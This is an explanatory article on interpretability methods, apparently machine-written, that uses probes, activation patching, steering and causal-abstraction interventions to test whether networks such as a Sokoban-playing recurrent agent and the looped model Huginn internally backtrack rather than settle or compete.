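# Causal interventions that test whether a neural network backtracks internally

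## What internal backtracking is, and what can be mistaken for it

Backtracking is a search method in which a program builds a solution one step at a time. When it reaches a dead end, it undoes its latest steps, returns to the last point where it had another option, and tries that option. Programs that solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles commonly work this way. Some neural networks seem to do something similar, although nobody programmed them to. Researchers who read a network's plan from its activations (the numbers its units compute while it processes an input) sometimes see the plan switch from one option to another. The switch could be a backtrack, or it could come from a process that involves no dead end. Researchers can't tell which by watching the plan alone, but they sometimes can by changing the activations and observing the effects.

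### From search programs to networks

*Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general backtracking procedure. The program keeps a path that at first holds only the starting state. It picks the next candidate action from the last state on the path and works out which state would follow. If the new state is valid, the program adds it to the end of the path. At a dead end, it removes the last state and continues from the one before it. The search succeeds when the last state is the goal and fails when the path is empty.

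In a simple maze, a corridor leads from the entrance to a fork. The left passage heads straight towards the exit but stops at a wall after five squares. The right passage is winding but reaches the exit. A backtracking program that tries left first will hit the wall, delete those five squares from its path, keep the corridor, and turn right at the fork. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes this return as a transition from a state s_i to an earlier state s_j, with j < i, and distinguishes pruning the failed branch from recovering the earlier state. A program that pruned the branch without recovering the earlier state would lose the corridor as well.

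A network has no separate list to hold its path, but it may have an internal plan, meaning future moves or a tentative answer that its activations represent before it acts or replies. An internal backtrack begins with a dead-end signal, which is activity in the network that marks the current partial plan as blocked or wrong. This signal causes the retraction, in which the failed part of the plan is removed and the earlier part stays in place. In the resumption, the search continues from a branch point, a place where more than one continuation was available. In the maze, the signal at the wall would cause the five squares of the left passage to fade from the plan. The corridor would remain, and the right passage would start to fill in from the fork.

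Internal backtracking has a strict and a weak sense. The strict sense requires a record, in the network's activations, of which branches the search has rejected. The maze program keeps a similar record of the options it has used up at each fork, so it does not enter the left passage twice. The weak sense requires only that a dead-end signal cause the retraction and that the search resume elsewhere, so a network that backtracks in this sense might enter the left passage again once the signal had faded. The best-documented claim of internal backtracking, which concerns a puzzle-playing network described below, uses the weak sense, and so does "internal backtrack" without a qualifier.

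Two other uses of "backtracking" cause confusion. Some papers use it to mean working backward from a goal, such as starting at the exit of a maze and extending a route towards the entrance. This kind of search doesn't require a failure, though it can also hit a dead end and backtrack in the sense used here. In the literature on causality, a "backtracking" counterfactual changes events upstream of the event in question, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains. The experiments on networks use ordinary interventions, which leave everything upstream unchanged.

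### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from a network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. For each square of the board, the probe takes 32 activations, g, from one layer and outputs one of five labels: the next box to leave the square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will leave it again. The probe scores each label k by taking the dot product of g with that label's vector, w_k.

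An accurate probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports decoders that estimated the length of an agent's upcoming route with a median error of one step. Yet replacing activations at single layers did not change the agent's next action in any of 456 runs. The network may still use this information, since other layers may carry copies of it, but the result means that being able to decode a plan is not enough to conclude that the network uses it.

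Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. If performance falls, the network depended on the component in some way, but the fall alone does not show what the component contributed.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) used it on models that reason in internal states instead of written words. The researchers paired problems with different answers, ran both, and copied the internal state at one step from the second run into the first. They left the earlier computation alone, let the model recompute all the later states, and counted how often the first run's answer switched to the second problem's answer. A switch means the copied state carried something the later computation relied on.

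Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the network toward a behaviour. Bush and colleagues used the vectors their probes had learned, adding the vector w_k to the activations at a square to make the network represent that square with label k. In levels built so that a box could take a short or a long route, steering toward the long route succeeded in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% for vectors from untrained probes. So the information that the trained probes read helps determine what the network does.

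### Sokoban and the DRC

That puzzle is Sokoban, in which an agent moves around walls on a small grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. Much of the evidence on internal plans comes from the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that learns Sokoban by trial and error from rewards, with no built-in simulator of the game. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs them three times per game step, and each pass is called a tick. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid laid out like the board, so each activation corresponds to a particular square.

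Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, hold the plan. In the simplest kind, a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in the channel's direction, such as right. Other path channels combine several directions. To remove the long-term information stored in the path channels, the researchers set each channel's previous value to zero and recomputed its activation from the previous observation only. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. Editing the box-movement channels produced an intended alternative action in 86.3%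 of tests.

The plan grows forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares per tick. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and these values are the leading candidate for a dead-end signal in this network.

Before anyone had found the path channels, probes had already shown plans changing. Bush and colleagues display a case in which the decoded plan first sends a box along an obvious but impossible route, then switches to a longer one that works. They describe the agent as evaluating the first route and concluding that it is infeasible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report a similar revision in their own DRC(3,3), where the decoded route of one box starts out down and to the right and later changes. Their conclusion was more cautious. They held, with low confidence, that the network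 does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best, partly because they could not find a representation of each plan's value.

### Six lookalikes

A lookalike is a process that makes the decoded plan change as it would in a backtrack, but without a backtrack's causal steps. Suppose a probe in the maze above decodes "left at the fork" on the third tick and "right at the fork" on the ninth. Each of the following processes would produce those readings.

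**Winner-takes-all competition** can be mistaken for backtracking. Suppose both passages are active in the network from the start and inhibit each other, with left slightly stronger, so the probe reads left. Right then gains a small advantage and suppresses left, and the reading flips even though nothing has marked the left passage as blocked. The DRC does contain such competition. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box and found that both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one shut the other off within two game steps. When they set the connections between the two directions' channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Competition can also be the last stage of a real backtrack, in which a dead-end signal weakens one branch and a rival takes over, so an experimenter who finds competition still has to determine what caused the switch.

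**Gradual settling.** The network first favours the left passage because it points towards the exit, a cue that is quick to compute. Slower computation then adds a little support for the right passage on every tick until that support outweighs the early guess. Unlike competition, this requires only accumulating evidence, not inhibition between two full plans. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern in ordinary language models as an "initial guess followed by smooth refinement". When the initial guess is wrong, smooth refinement changes which option the model favours.

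**A restart from scratch** can be mistaken for backtracking. The network reacts to the wall, but it clears the whole plan, including the corridor, and plans again from the entrance. A probe that covers only the fork won't show the difference. Restarts are common in written reasoning. Cai and colleagues found that small language models working on an arithmetic puzzle often redid the whole calculation instead of finding the faulty step, a habit they call "lazy".

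A reaction to new input can be mistaken for internal backtracking. If someone closes a door in the left passage of a maze, for example, the plan changes because the maze has changed. Bush and colleagues tested levels in which walls appear and disappear, and found that the DRC's plans adapt. The agent's own moves also change the input. After each push, the DRC receives an updated view of the board, which erases the move just made from the path channels. That part of the plan disappears only because the agent has carried it out. Holding the view fixed for several steps while the agent stands still rules out new input as the explanation. Bush and colleagues used five such "thinking steps", or 15 ticks.

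**A probe's reading can change while the plan stays the same.** A probe learns whatever predicts its label, which may include activity that accompanies the plan without driving it. If it has learned partly from the passage the network is currently examining, its output will flip when the network examines another passage, even if the planned route hasn't changed. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that earlier probes on the DRC had this fault to a degree, giving weight to channels that correlated with the plan without driving it, and that interventions through these probes worked less well than interventions on the path channels. The reading also depends on the decoder. Lu and colleagues decoded the same internal state of a language model with two methods and got digits from one and words like "unity" and "friendships" from the other.

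A language model can write "wait" and change its answer without backtracking internally. When describing a route, it may write "left... wait, that is blocked, go right" even though its activations favoured right before the first word, or still favour left afterwards. The wording doesn't show whether the model's internal plan changed, so this has to be tested by intervening on the model.

### What readings alone leave open: the Huginn study

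*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, preprint, February 2026) makes the most direct claim that a language model backtracks internally. Cui and Ye studied Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the question, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers turn the result into a prediction. Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of repeats, the final layers can produce a prediction after any repeat. Cui and Ye ran the block 30 times and, after each repeat, recorded the probability the model gave each of four possible answers.

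Cui and Ye used a test set of 260 questions, ranging from factual recall to arithmetic and deliberately misleading items, and presented each question with its answers in 25 random orders. One question notes that starfish are not fish and asks what they are classified as. Probability is spread over the options at first, then concentrates on "fish", and finally on "echinoderm". Cui and Ye count a reversal when one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps and the final answer, a different one, later leads for at least three. Reversals occurred in 32% of items. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question in 72% of reversals, the second closest in 22%, and the least similar in 6%.

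Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%, one answer in four. But the figures for the three distractors add up to 100%, which leaves no room for reversals away from the correct answer. Chance would then be a third, and 72% is still more than double that. A better comparison would be how often the closest distractor leads early on in questions where no reversal follows. If it usually leads there too, the 72% describes what the model tends to guess first and has little to do with how it drops a guess.

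The accuracy figures have a similar problem, because they compare different questions. Cui and Ye report that items with a reversal are answered 34% more accurately than the rest, and write that the model is more accurate "specifically because it revises". The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals and is by definition the final one, so accuracy on those items must be about 52%. Accuracy on items without a reversal would then be roughly 39% if the advantage is relative, or 18%, which is worse than guessing, if it is in percentage points. Gradual settling would also produce an advantage, since slow evidence can overturn a wrong first guess that the model would keep if the evidence were too weak. Showing that revising caused the gain would require blocking the reversal and checking whether accuracy on the same questions falls.

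Cui and Ye changed the answer options. When the distractors were obviously unrelated, the probabilities stopped changing in about 35% fewer steps than on ordinary questions. (The abstract gives the reduction as 54%, but that is how many more steps the ordinary questions took.) When the correct answer was removed, probability stayed spread out for all 30 steps. These are causal effects of the question on the model, and they show that its computation adapts to difficulty, but they fit settling just as well as backtracking. When no distractor is plausible, the quick guess and the slow evidence agree from the start, and when no option is right, little evidence builds up for any of them. Neither change intervenes on a dead-end signal inside the model.

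The three-step rule is easy to satisfy. Suppose L, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "fish" to that of "echinoderm", equals 2 − 0.2i after step i, and the other two options stay well behind. "Fish" leads for nine steps, the two are level at step 10, and "echinoderm" leads from step 11 to the end. The rule counts this as a reversal, even though every step, including step 10, lowers L by the same 0.2.

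Huginn's design is a reason to take this reading seriously. Cui and Ye write each state as a function of the previous state alone, but Lu and colleagues' detailed description of the same architecture shows that the recurrence starts from random noise and that the processed question enters the block again on every repeat. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, intervened on this repeated input. They concluded that Huginn maintains content by continually recomputing it from the question, without a memory buffer, and that edits to its internal states take effect only within a window of about two repeats. An early answer could therefore disappear because the model stopped regenerating it, with no separate step to withdraw it. This result makes settling more plausible in Huginn but does not establish it, because Wang and Reid did not study reversals between answers.

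The task also cannot distinguish a backtrack to a branch point from a restart from scratch, because a choice among four answers has no earlier part to keep. Problems with intermediate results would separate the two. Lu and colleagues followed Huginn through sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, where 6 is the intermediate result and 7 the final one. Both numbers rose quickly among the model's candidate outputs, and around the sixth repeat they swapped ranks in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating the outcome there, but the only evidence is again that two curves cross. They name activation patching as a possible next step.

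## What each explanation predicts when the network is intervened on

Two explanations can fit the same readings from a network and still predict different results from an intervention. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify pictures of three digits in which the hue of the ink tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on new pictures of this kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers conflicted with the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. To narrow down the possible explanations, the researchers list them, choose an intervention for which some predict different outcomes, discard those that the result contradicts, and repeat until the remaining ones make the same predictions. To apply this method to a plan that switches, we need to define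 backtracking and the rival explanations precisely.

### Backtracking as a model with three variables

The model and the maze below are constructions for illustration, and the predictions are derivations from them, not experimental results. The model has three variables, each with a value at every step t:

- p, the current path, is a list of squares in order.
- K, the set of rejected branches, names each branch by its first square.
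- c, the dead-end flag, is 1 when the last square of p is not the exit and has no open onward square outside K. Otherwise it is 0.

One rule turns the values at step t into the path and the set at step t + 1:

- If c = 1, delete p back to the last branch point with an untried branch, and add the abandoned branch to K.
- If c = 0, extend p by one square and leave K as it is.

The flag corresponds to the dead-end signal, the deletion to the retraction, and the next extension to the resumption. A network that backtracks in the strict sense must have activations that play the role of K, while one that backtracks in the weak sense needs only activations that play the roles of p and c.

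We can number the squares of the maze with the corridor and the fork from 1 to 18. The corridor, or trunk, is squares 1 to 4, and square 4 is the branch point. The left passage is squares 5 to 9 and ends at a wall. The right passage is squares 10 to 17 and leads to the exit, square 18. The search starts on square 1 at step 1, tries left first as before, and runs as follows.

| Step | Path p | Flag c | Rejected set K |
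|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1–4 | 0 | empty |
| 9 | 1–9 | 1 | empty |
| 10 | 1–4 | 0 | {5} |
| 11 | 1–4, 10 | 0 | {5} |
| 19 | 1–4, 10–18 | 0 | {5} |

A second version, the open maze, has no wall after square 9, so the left passage leads straight to the exit. In this maze, the path reaches square 18 at step 10 and the flag stays at 0.

### The three interventions on the model

In causal inference, do(c = 1) means setting c to 1 regardless of the value the path and the maze would have given it, while leaving every other rule unchanged.

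In the open maze, the intervention do(c = 1) writes in a false dead-end signal. Suppose a pulse sets the flag at step 9 only. The rule then deletes squares 5 to 9 and adds 5 to K. Square 10 enters the path at step 11, and the path reaches the exit at step 19. From step 10 on, the run is identical to the one in the blocked maze, even though the left passage is open.

Applying do(c = 0) in the blocked maze suppresses a real signal. The suppression has to be a clamp, because after a pulse the flag would return to 1 at step 10 and the retraction would come only one step late. If the clamp lasts from step 9 to step 18, the path stays at square 9, or runs on into the wall if the extension step does not check for walls. After the release, the flag is 1 at step 19 and the retraction follows at step 20, ten steps later than normal.

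Patching in a partial plan is the intervention do(p = p′), where p′ is a path from another run. If we replace the path 1–2 with 1–7 at step 2 in the blocked maze and let the rules compute everything else, the path reaches square 9 at step 4, retracts to square 4 at step 5, and enters square 10 at step 6. Each happens five steps earlier than without the patch, because the patch moved the path five squares closer to the wall.

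### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Researchers can test whether a network's activations play the roles of p, K and c with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately summarises a complicated system. In the version in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the researcher proposes an alignment between the network and the algorithm. The alignment assigns a separate group of the network's units to each variable of the algorithm, ignores the remaining units, and translates each group's activations into a value of its variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network's activations and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

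The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses activation patching to copy the values of one group of units from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, and makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes, where the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then whether those two results are equal. Suppose the base input is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, so the answer is "false". In the source input, the first pair is a square and a triangle, which do not match. Copying "the first pair does not match" into the base run should change the answer to "true", because neither pair would then match. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm and verified that the two agreed under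 all such swaps.

Unlike the shapes task, backtracking repeats the same operation many times. The sorting algorithm bubble sort also repeats, and Geiger and colleagues handle this by giving each pass through the list its own variables. The same method works for the maze, with a separate p, K and c for each step.

The two mazes suit an interchange intervention because at step 9 the model has the same path and the same empty K in both, and only the flag differs. Copying the flag from the blocked run into the open run amounts to do(c = 1), and copying it the other way amounts to do(c = 0). The copied activations are values the network actually produces. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason several researchers prefer such swaps to adding noise or setting activations to constants.

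A successful swap can still mislead if the researcher has searched for the alignment. This search often involves learning a map from the activations to new coordinates, one of which is meant to represent the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network if the map is unrestricted. In its experiments, almost every swap succeeded even in randomly initialised networks.

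Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a linear map can combine it with the direction in the activations that makes the next verb singular or plural. Swapping the combined feature between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose its verbs by gender. Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

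The same error could produce a false dead-end flag. One direction might become active when there is a wall but have no effect on the plan, while another might push the plan to the right for unrelated reasons. A learned map that combined the two would pass both the do(c = 1) and do(c = 0) tests. Researchers can partly guard against this by changing only the first direction and checking whether the plan still changes. The error is less likely with the DRC's path channels, because researchers read them directly from the network's state without learning a map.

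### What the rival explanations predict

Competition, gradual settling and restarting predict different results from backtracking under the same three interventions. If the network works by competition or settling, it has no dead-end flag, so the experimenter is changing whatever activity looked like one.

Under the competition explanation, let d be the strength of left minus the strength of right, and suppose the mutual inhibition multiplies d by 1.5 at each step until one route is off. If d is 0.2, a pulse that takes 0.1 from left leaves it ahead, and its lead grows again. A pulse that takes 0.3 puts right ahead by 0.1, and right wins. The outcome depends on whether the pulse is larger than the lead, and adding 0.3 to right would have the same effect as taking 0.3 from left. Suppressing activity has no effect if that activity played no part in the competition. If it was part of the inhibition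 between the routes, both routes stay active, as happened in the DRC when Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections. Patching in the path 1–7 strengthens left, which slows or prevents a later switch to right.

The formula from the starfish example also works for gradual settling here. L now compares support for left with support for right. In the blocked maze it is again 2 − 0.2t, so the routes are level at step 10. In the open maze the slow evidence also favours left, so L is 2 + 0.2t and reaches 3.8 at step 9. A pulse that subtracts 1 at that step leaves left ahead. A pulse that subtracts 4.4 puts right ahead for three steps, until the slow evidence brings L back to zero and left regains the lead. In the blocked maze, suppressing activity that supplies half of the slow evidence from the start would halve the slope, so the routes would be level at step 20. Patching in the left path might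 add 1 to L, which would delay the switch from step 10 to step 15, whereas under backtracking the same patch makes the retraction come five steps earlier.

A restart also responds to a real flag, so it differs from backtracking only in how much of the path it clears. If the network keeps a record that it rejected left, square 10 enters the path three steps later than it would after a backtrack, because the network has to add squares 2 to 4 again first. Without that record, it would go left again after the restart.

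| Intervention | Backtracking | Competition | Gradual settling | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False signal: do(c = 1) at step 9, open maze | Squares 5–9 disappear, 1–4 stay, 10 enters at step 11 | Switch only if the pulse exceeds left's lead; right already active | Left stays ahead, or loses the lead and regains it | Squares 2–9 disappear, 10 enters at step 14 |
| Suppressed signal: do(c = 0) at steps 9–18, blocked maze | Path stuck at 9; retraction to 4 at step 20 | Normal switch, or both routes stay active | Switch on time or late, without waiting for the release | Path stuck at 9; cleared to 1 at step 20 |
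| Patched plan: do(p = 1–7) at step 2, blocked maze | Retraction to 4 at step 5, five steps early | Switch late or absent | Switch late | Cleared to 1 at step 5, 10 enters at step 9 |

A real network may take several ticks to do what the model's rule does in one step, so the order of events and the direction of the change matter more than the exact number of steps.

A network may also fit none of the four columns. The method of Khanzadeh and colleagues guarantees a correct answer only if the true explanation is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the method could reach a wrong conclusion without warning. Adding 20 randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these failures. For the maze, this suggests adding interventions that were not chosen to separate the columns, such as changes to unrelated squares.

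A network may also backtrack on some levels and settle on others. An average over all levels would then match neither column well. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by dividing the inputs into those where a causal hypothesis predicts the results of swaps well and those where it does not, then looking for what distinguishes the two groups. In Sokoban, the distinguishing property might be the length of the blocked route.

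### Readouts that separate the explanations

How far the path withdraws shows whether the network returns to a branch point. A false flag at square 6 should remove two squares, and one at square 9 should remove five, leaving the path ending at square 4 in both cases. A stronger test adds a side passage at square 7. A flag at square 9 should then remove only squares 8 and 9, because square 7 is now the last branch point with an untried branch. A loss of activation that spread a fixed distance from the intervention would pass at most one of these tests.

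A backtrack should leave the trunk in place, but a network that restarts might clear the trunk and rebuild it between two readings, which would look the same. A maze with two equally short corridors to the fork would distinguish the two cases. Suppose the network normally uses squares 2 and 3, and the experimenter patches in a path that runs through 2′ and 3′ instead and continues into the left passage. If the network backtracks, 2′ and 3′ should stay in the path, but if it restarts, it should rebuild its usual corridor through 2 and 3. This design is a proposal, and none of the published experiments on the DRC or Huginn described so far has used it.

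The most informative test of competition is to probe the network before the intervention. If the right passage is already active while the plan still goes left, a competing plan already exists and can take over. If it is inactive, the network has to build the route after the switch, starting from square 10. In the DRC, the best squares to probe are those next to the fork, because that network also grows plans backward from the targets, so activity near the exit may be unrelated to the choice at the fork. The probe must also be sensitive enough to detect a weak plan, since otherwise failing to find one would be little evidence that it is absent.

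After the intervention ends, the rejected branch can return unless something keeps it out. Under K, a pulse of the false flag rules out the left passage for the rest of the run. In the settling example, the left passage comes back because evidence for it keeps accumulating. In competition, the new winner suppresses the left passage and can keep it out without any record of a failure. The return of the rejected branch is therefore evidence against K, but its absence doesn't establish K because competition can also produce it.

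Delay is the hardest readout to interpret. The rule in the model deletes any number of squares in one step, so it predicts no relation between delay and distance. In the DRC, however, each convolution combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, and Taufeeque and colleagues point out that information therefore moves one square in each direction per convolution. They report that negative values travel along a path through the same connections that extend it. If a retraction works this way, a signal that starts eight squares past the fork should take longer to change the plan at the fork than one that starts two squares past it. If the routes only compete at the fork, the delay should depend on the size of one route's lead over the other, not on the distance to the wall. But the travelling signal could also trigger competition at the fork, which would produce the same longer delay,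 so delay can show where the change started but not how the network chooses the next route. Delay also has to be measured at every tick, because Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans extend 7 to 10 squares within the first four game steps on a large level, and readings taken once per game step could miss much of the difference.

### Why both injection and suppression are needed

Under the philosopher David Lewis's widely used definition of causal dependence, an event E depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred (summarised in Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*). Injecting a false flag tests the first condition, sufficiency, and suppressing a real flag tests the second, necessity.

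A network can pass the injection test and fail the suppression test, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with logic gates. Suppose a network has two detectors, one for walls and one for a lack of progress, and either can trigger a retraction, as in an OR gate. Injecting the wall signal causes a retraction, but suppressing it at a real dead end changes nothing, because the other detector still fires. Suppose instead that the retraction needs both signals, as in an AND gate. Suppressing the wall signal then prevents the retraction, but injecting it in an open passage does nothing, because the second signal is missing. In either network, an experimenter who ran only the failed test would wrongly conclude that the wall signal plays no part. A network can also behave like an OR gate if other components compensate when one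 is disabled.

Each test can also give a false positive. Injecting a strong enough negative value could erase squares from the plan even if the network never produces such a value at a dead end, so a successful injection doesn't show that the network normally uses the signal. Suppression might appear to succeed because it damaged the network's ability to change its plan at all. The open maze is a control for this second case. The flag would be 0 there anyway, so clamping it at 0 should leave the run unchanged. If the plan stalls in the open maze as well, the clamp has interfered with something other than the dead-end signal.

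Neuroscientists pair the two kinds of experiment for similar reasons. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes silencing a brain region as a test of whether a behaviour requires it, and stimulation as the complementary test. In one experiment it reviews, stimulating cells in one area of the auditory cortex biased monkeys' decisions towards the sounds those cells were tuned to, while stimulating another area did not.

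In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for networks includes this pair, a simpler replacement that preserves the behaviour, and effects that carry over to examples the researchers did not use to find the mechanism. Testing whether the effects of a dead-end signal carry over would mean finding the signal on one set of levels and intervening on another.

### Why a changed action is weak evidence

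Many experiments measure only whether the network's next action or final answer changes. In the open maze, an intervention that changes the choice at square 4 from left to right is consistent with a backtrack, a restart, a large enough push to a competitor, or a change that didn't affect the plan. The DRC has channels that hold only the agent's next move, downstream of the channels that hold the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues produced an alternative action in 99.7% of tests by editing one group of these next-move channels. Editing the box-movement channels, which carry the plan, changed the action less often, even though it gives more information about planning.

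An unchanged action can be equally misleading, because an intervention can cause a real backtrack without changing the final route. In the blocked maze, a false flag at step 6 makes the model abandon the left passage early. It then goes right, as it would have done anyway, and reaches the exit at step 16 instead of step 19.

Interchange intervention accuracy, the standard score for interchange interventions, has this weakness because it measures only the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that the score uses only the algorithm's output and ignores its variables and mechanisms. A test of backtracking should instead compare the decoded path with p at every step after the swap.

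*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets out requirements of this kind. Each step of the proposed algorithm must match the corresponding part of the network, both when tested alone and when chained to the steps before it. The chained test matters because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps matched in 95% of cases and the errors were independent, all ten would match in about 60%.

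### Networks that search in parallel or keep no record

Some networks search without backtracking. Palumbo and colleagues studied one that decides whether a logical formula with up to five true-or-false variables has a solution. They found that it evaluates different complete assignments of the variables, of which there are at most 32, so it has no partial assignment to undo and no branch point to return to.

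A network that searched the maze in parallel would extend both passages from the fork at the same time. At step 9 its left path would end at square 9 and its right path at square 14. A false flag on the left path in the open maze would remove that path, but the right one would continue to square 15, so the prediction that the search restarts from square 10 would fail. The suppression test would also fail, because with the flag clamped in the blocked maze, the left path would remain at the wall while the right one reached the exit at step 13. Such a network might have a real dead-end signal that deletes failed paths, but it would not need the signal to find the exit. Unlike in competition, the two paths can remain active together without either weakening the other.

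Without K, the model's predictions differ after the retraction. In the open maze, a one-step pulse at step 9 still removes squares 5 to 9, but the search then turns left again, re-entering square 5 at step 11 and reaching the exit by its normal route through the left passage at step 16, six steps late. In the blocked maze, the model would never escape, since it would hit the same wall every six steps. A real network that solves such mazes without a record must have another mechanism that keeps it out of the left passage for long enough, such as a dead-end signal that fades slowly while the right passage gains strength.

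Another proposed experiment could distinguish a lasting record from a fading signal. The experimenter lets the network reject the left passage on its own in the blocked maze and build part of a path through the right one. The experimenter then patches the path back to squares 1 to 4, leaving the view of the maze and the activations suspected of holding K unchanged. A network with a record should go right again however long the experimenter waits before patching. If a fading signal kept the network out of the left passage, it should go right after a short wait and left after a long one. The patch has to remove all activity in the right passage, because leftover activity there would also send the plan to the right.

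## Writing in a false dead-end signal

In the three-variable model, an experimenter writes in a false dead-end signal by setting the variable c to 1. A network has no unit labelled c, so the experimenter has to find activity that plays its role, write that activity into a run whose path is open, and check that any change in the plan comes from the signal and not from the disturbance of writing it in. The protocol below is a proposal. In the nearest published experiment, Bush and colleagues steered the DRC towards one plan before it had formed another, so they did not test whether it would retract a plan.

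### Finding a signal to write in

The experimenter starts by collecting natural dead ends, which are runs where part of a plan disappears after the path meets an obstacle. In Sokoban, the obstacle isn't always a wall. Bush and colleagues show five levels in which the DRC first plans an impossible route for a box and then abandons the route. In two of them, the agent can't reach the square it must push from. In another, the box would block a corridor that the agent still needs. Activity that marks a wall may be absent in these cases, so it makes sense to analyse each kind of dead end separately.

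An automatic rule can find many more cases. Taufeeque and colleagues used one on 512 levels to select moments when the activation of a planned square fell by more than half in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had held a negative value. This rule suited their test of negative values, but it misses any retraction with a different cause. To search for an unknown signal, researchers could drop the condition about negative values and examine what came before every such fall. The agent should stand still throughout, because the DRC also erases moves from the plan once the agent has made them.

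Pairs of levels that differ by one wall help to isolate the signal. Let h_blocked and h_open be the activations at the wall's square in the two levels, at the last tick before the plan starts to weaken in the blocked one. Averaging their difference over many pairs gives a candidate vector:

v = average of (h_blocked − h_open)

This vector still reflects both the presence of a wall and the plan running into it. To remove the effect of the wall's presence, the experimenter can compute the same difference for walls that the route passes without hitting and subtract it from v. Targets offer another comparison, because a plan that reaches a target is finished and should stay. Taufeeque and colleagues found that negative contributions to the path channels stop the DRC from extending a plan beyond a target, as they do at a wall. If the same activity appears at walls and at targets, it may only stop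 a path from growing.

### Place, moment, size and duration

In the maze example, the experimenter should write the signal at square 9, the far end of the left passage. An edit at the fork could change the choice there directly, and an edit to all five squares of the passage would itself remove the plan. If the edit covers only square 9 and squares 5 to 8 also disappear from the plan, the network's own computation has to have removed them.

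In the DRC, the activations that represent a board square can be shifted a square or two from its position. Taufeeque and colleagues measured this shift for every channel by trying offsets of up to two squares and keeping the one at which the board and the future moves best predicted the activations. A few channels, including one for upward and one for downward box moves, represent a planned move with a negative value, so writing a negative number there would strengthen the plan. Copying the value that the same channel holds at a real wall is safer.

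Each layer of the DRC also has two kinds of memory, the cell state and the hidden state. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the first tick of every game step, performance fell by 21.28%. Doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The hidden state is therefore the more promising place to write, at least in their network. However, Bush and colleagues did change the behaviour of a differently trained DRC by writing to its cell state.

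The signal should arrive after the plan has entered the left passage, since otherwise there is nothing to retract. Its size is easiest to interpret as a dose, where 1 is the full natural difference between an open square and a wall. Suppose a path channel holds 0.6 at an open square on the planned route and −0.4 at a wall. A dose of d then gives 0.6 − d. A dose of 0.5 lowers the value to 0.1, and a dose of −0.2 raises it to 0.8, which should make the path more stable. A dose of 2 would give −1.4, which the network can never produce because each number in the hidden state is the product of two numbers between −1 and 1.

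Bush and colleagues multiplied their vectors by a range of strengths and found that both very low and very high strengths reduced success. They attribute the failures at high strength to activations outside the network's normal range. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues set the probe's output to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed vector. For a probe with vector p and a chosen output α, the edited activation is

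h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

The edit adds only enough to raise the probe's output to α, and nothing if the output is already that high. For a dead-end probe, α could be its average output at real dead ends. Researchers still need to choose α carefully, because high values made the agent act randomly.

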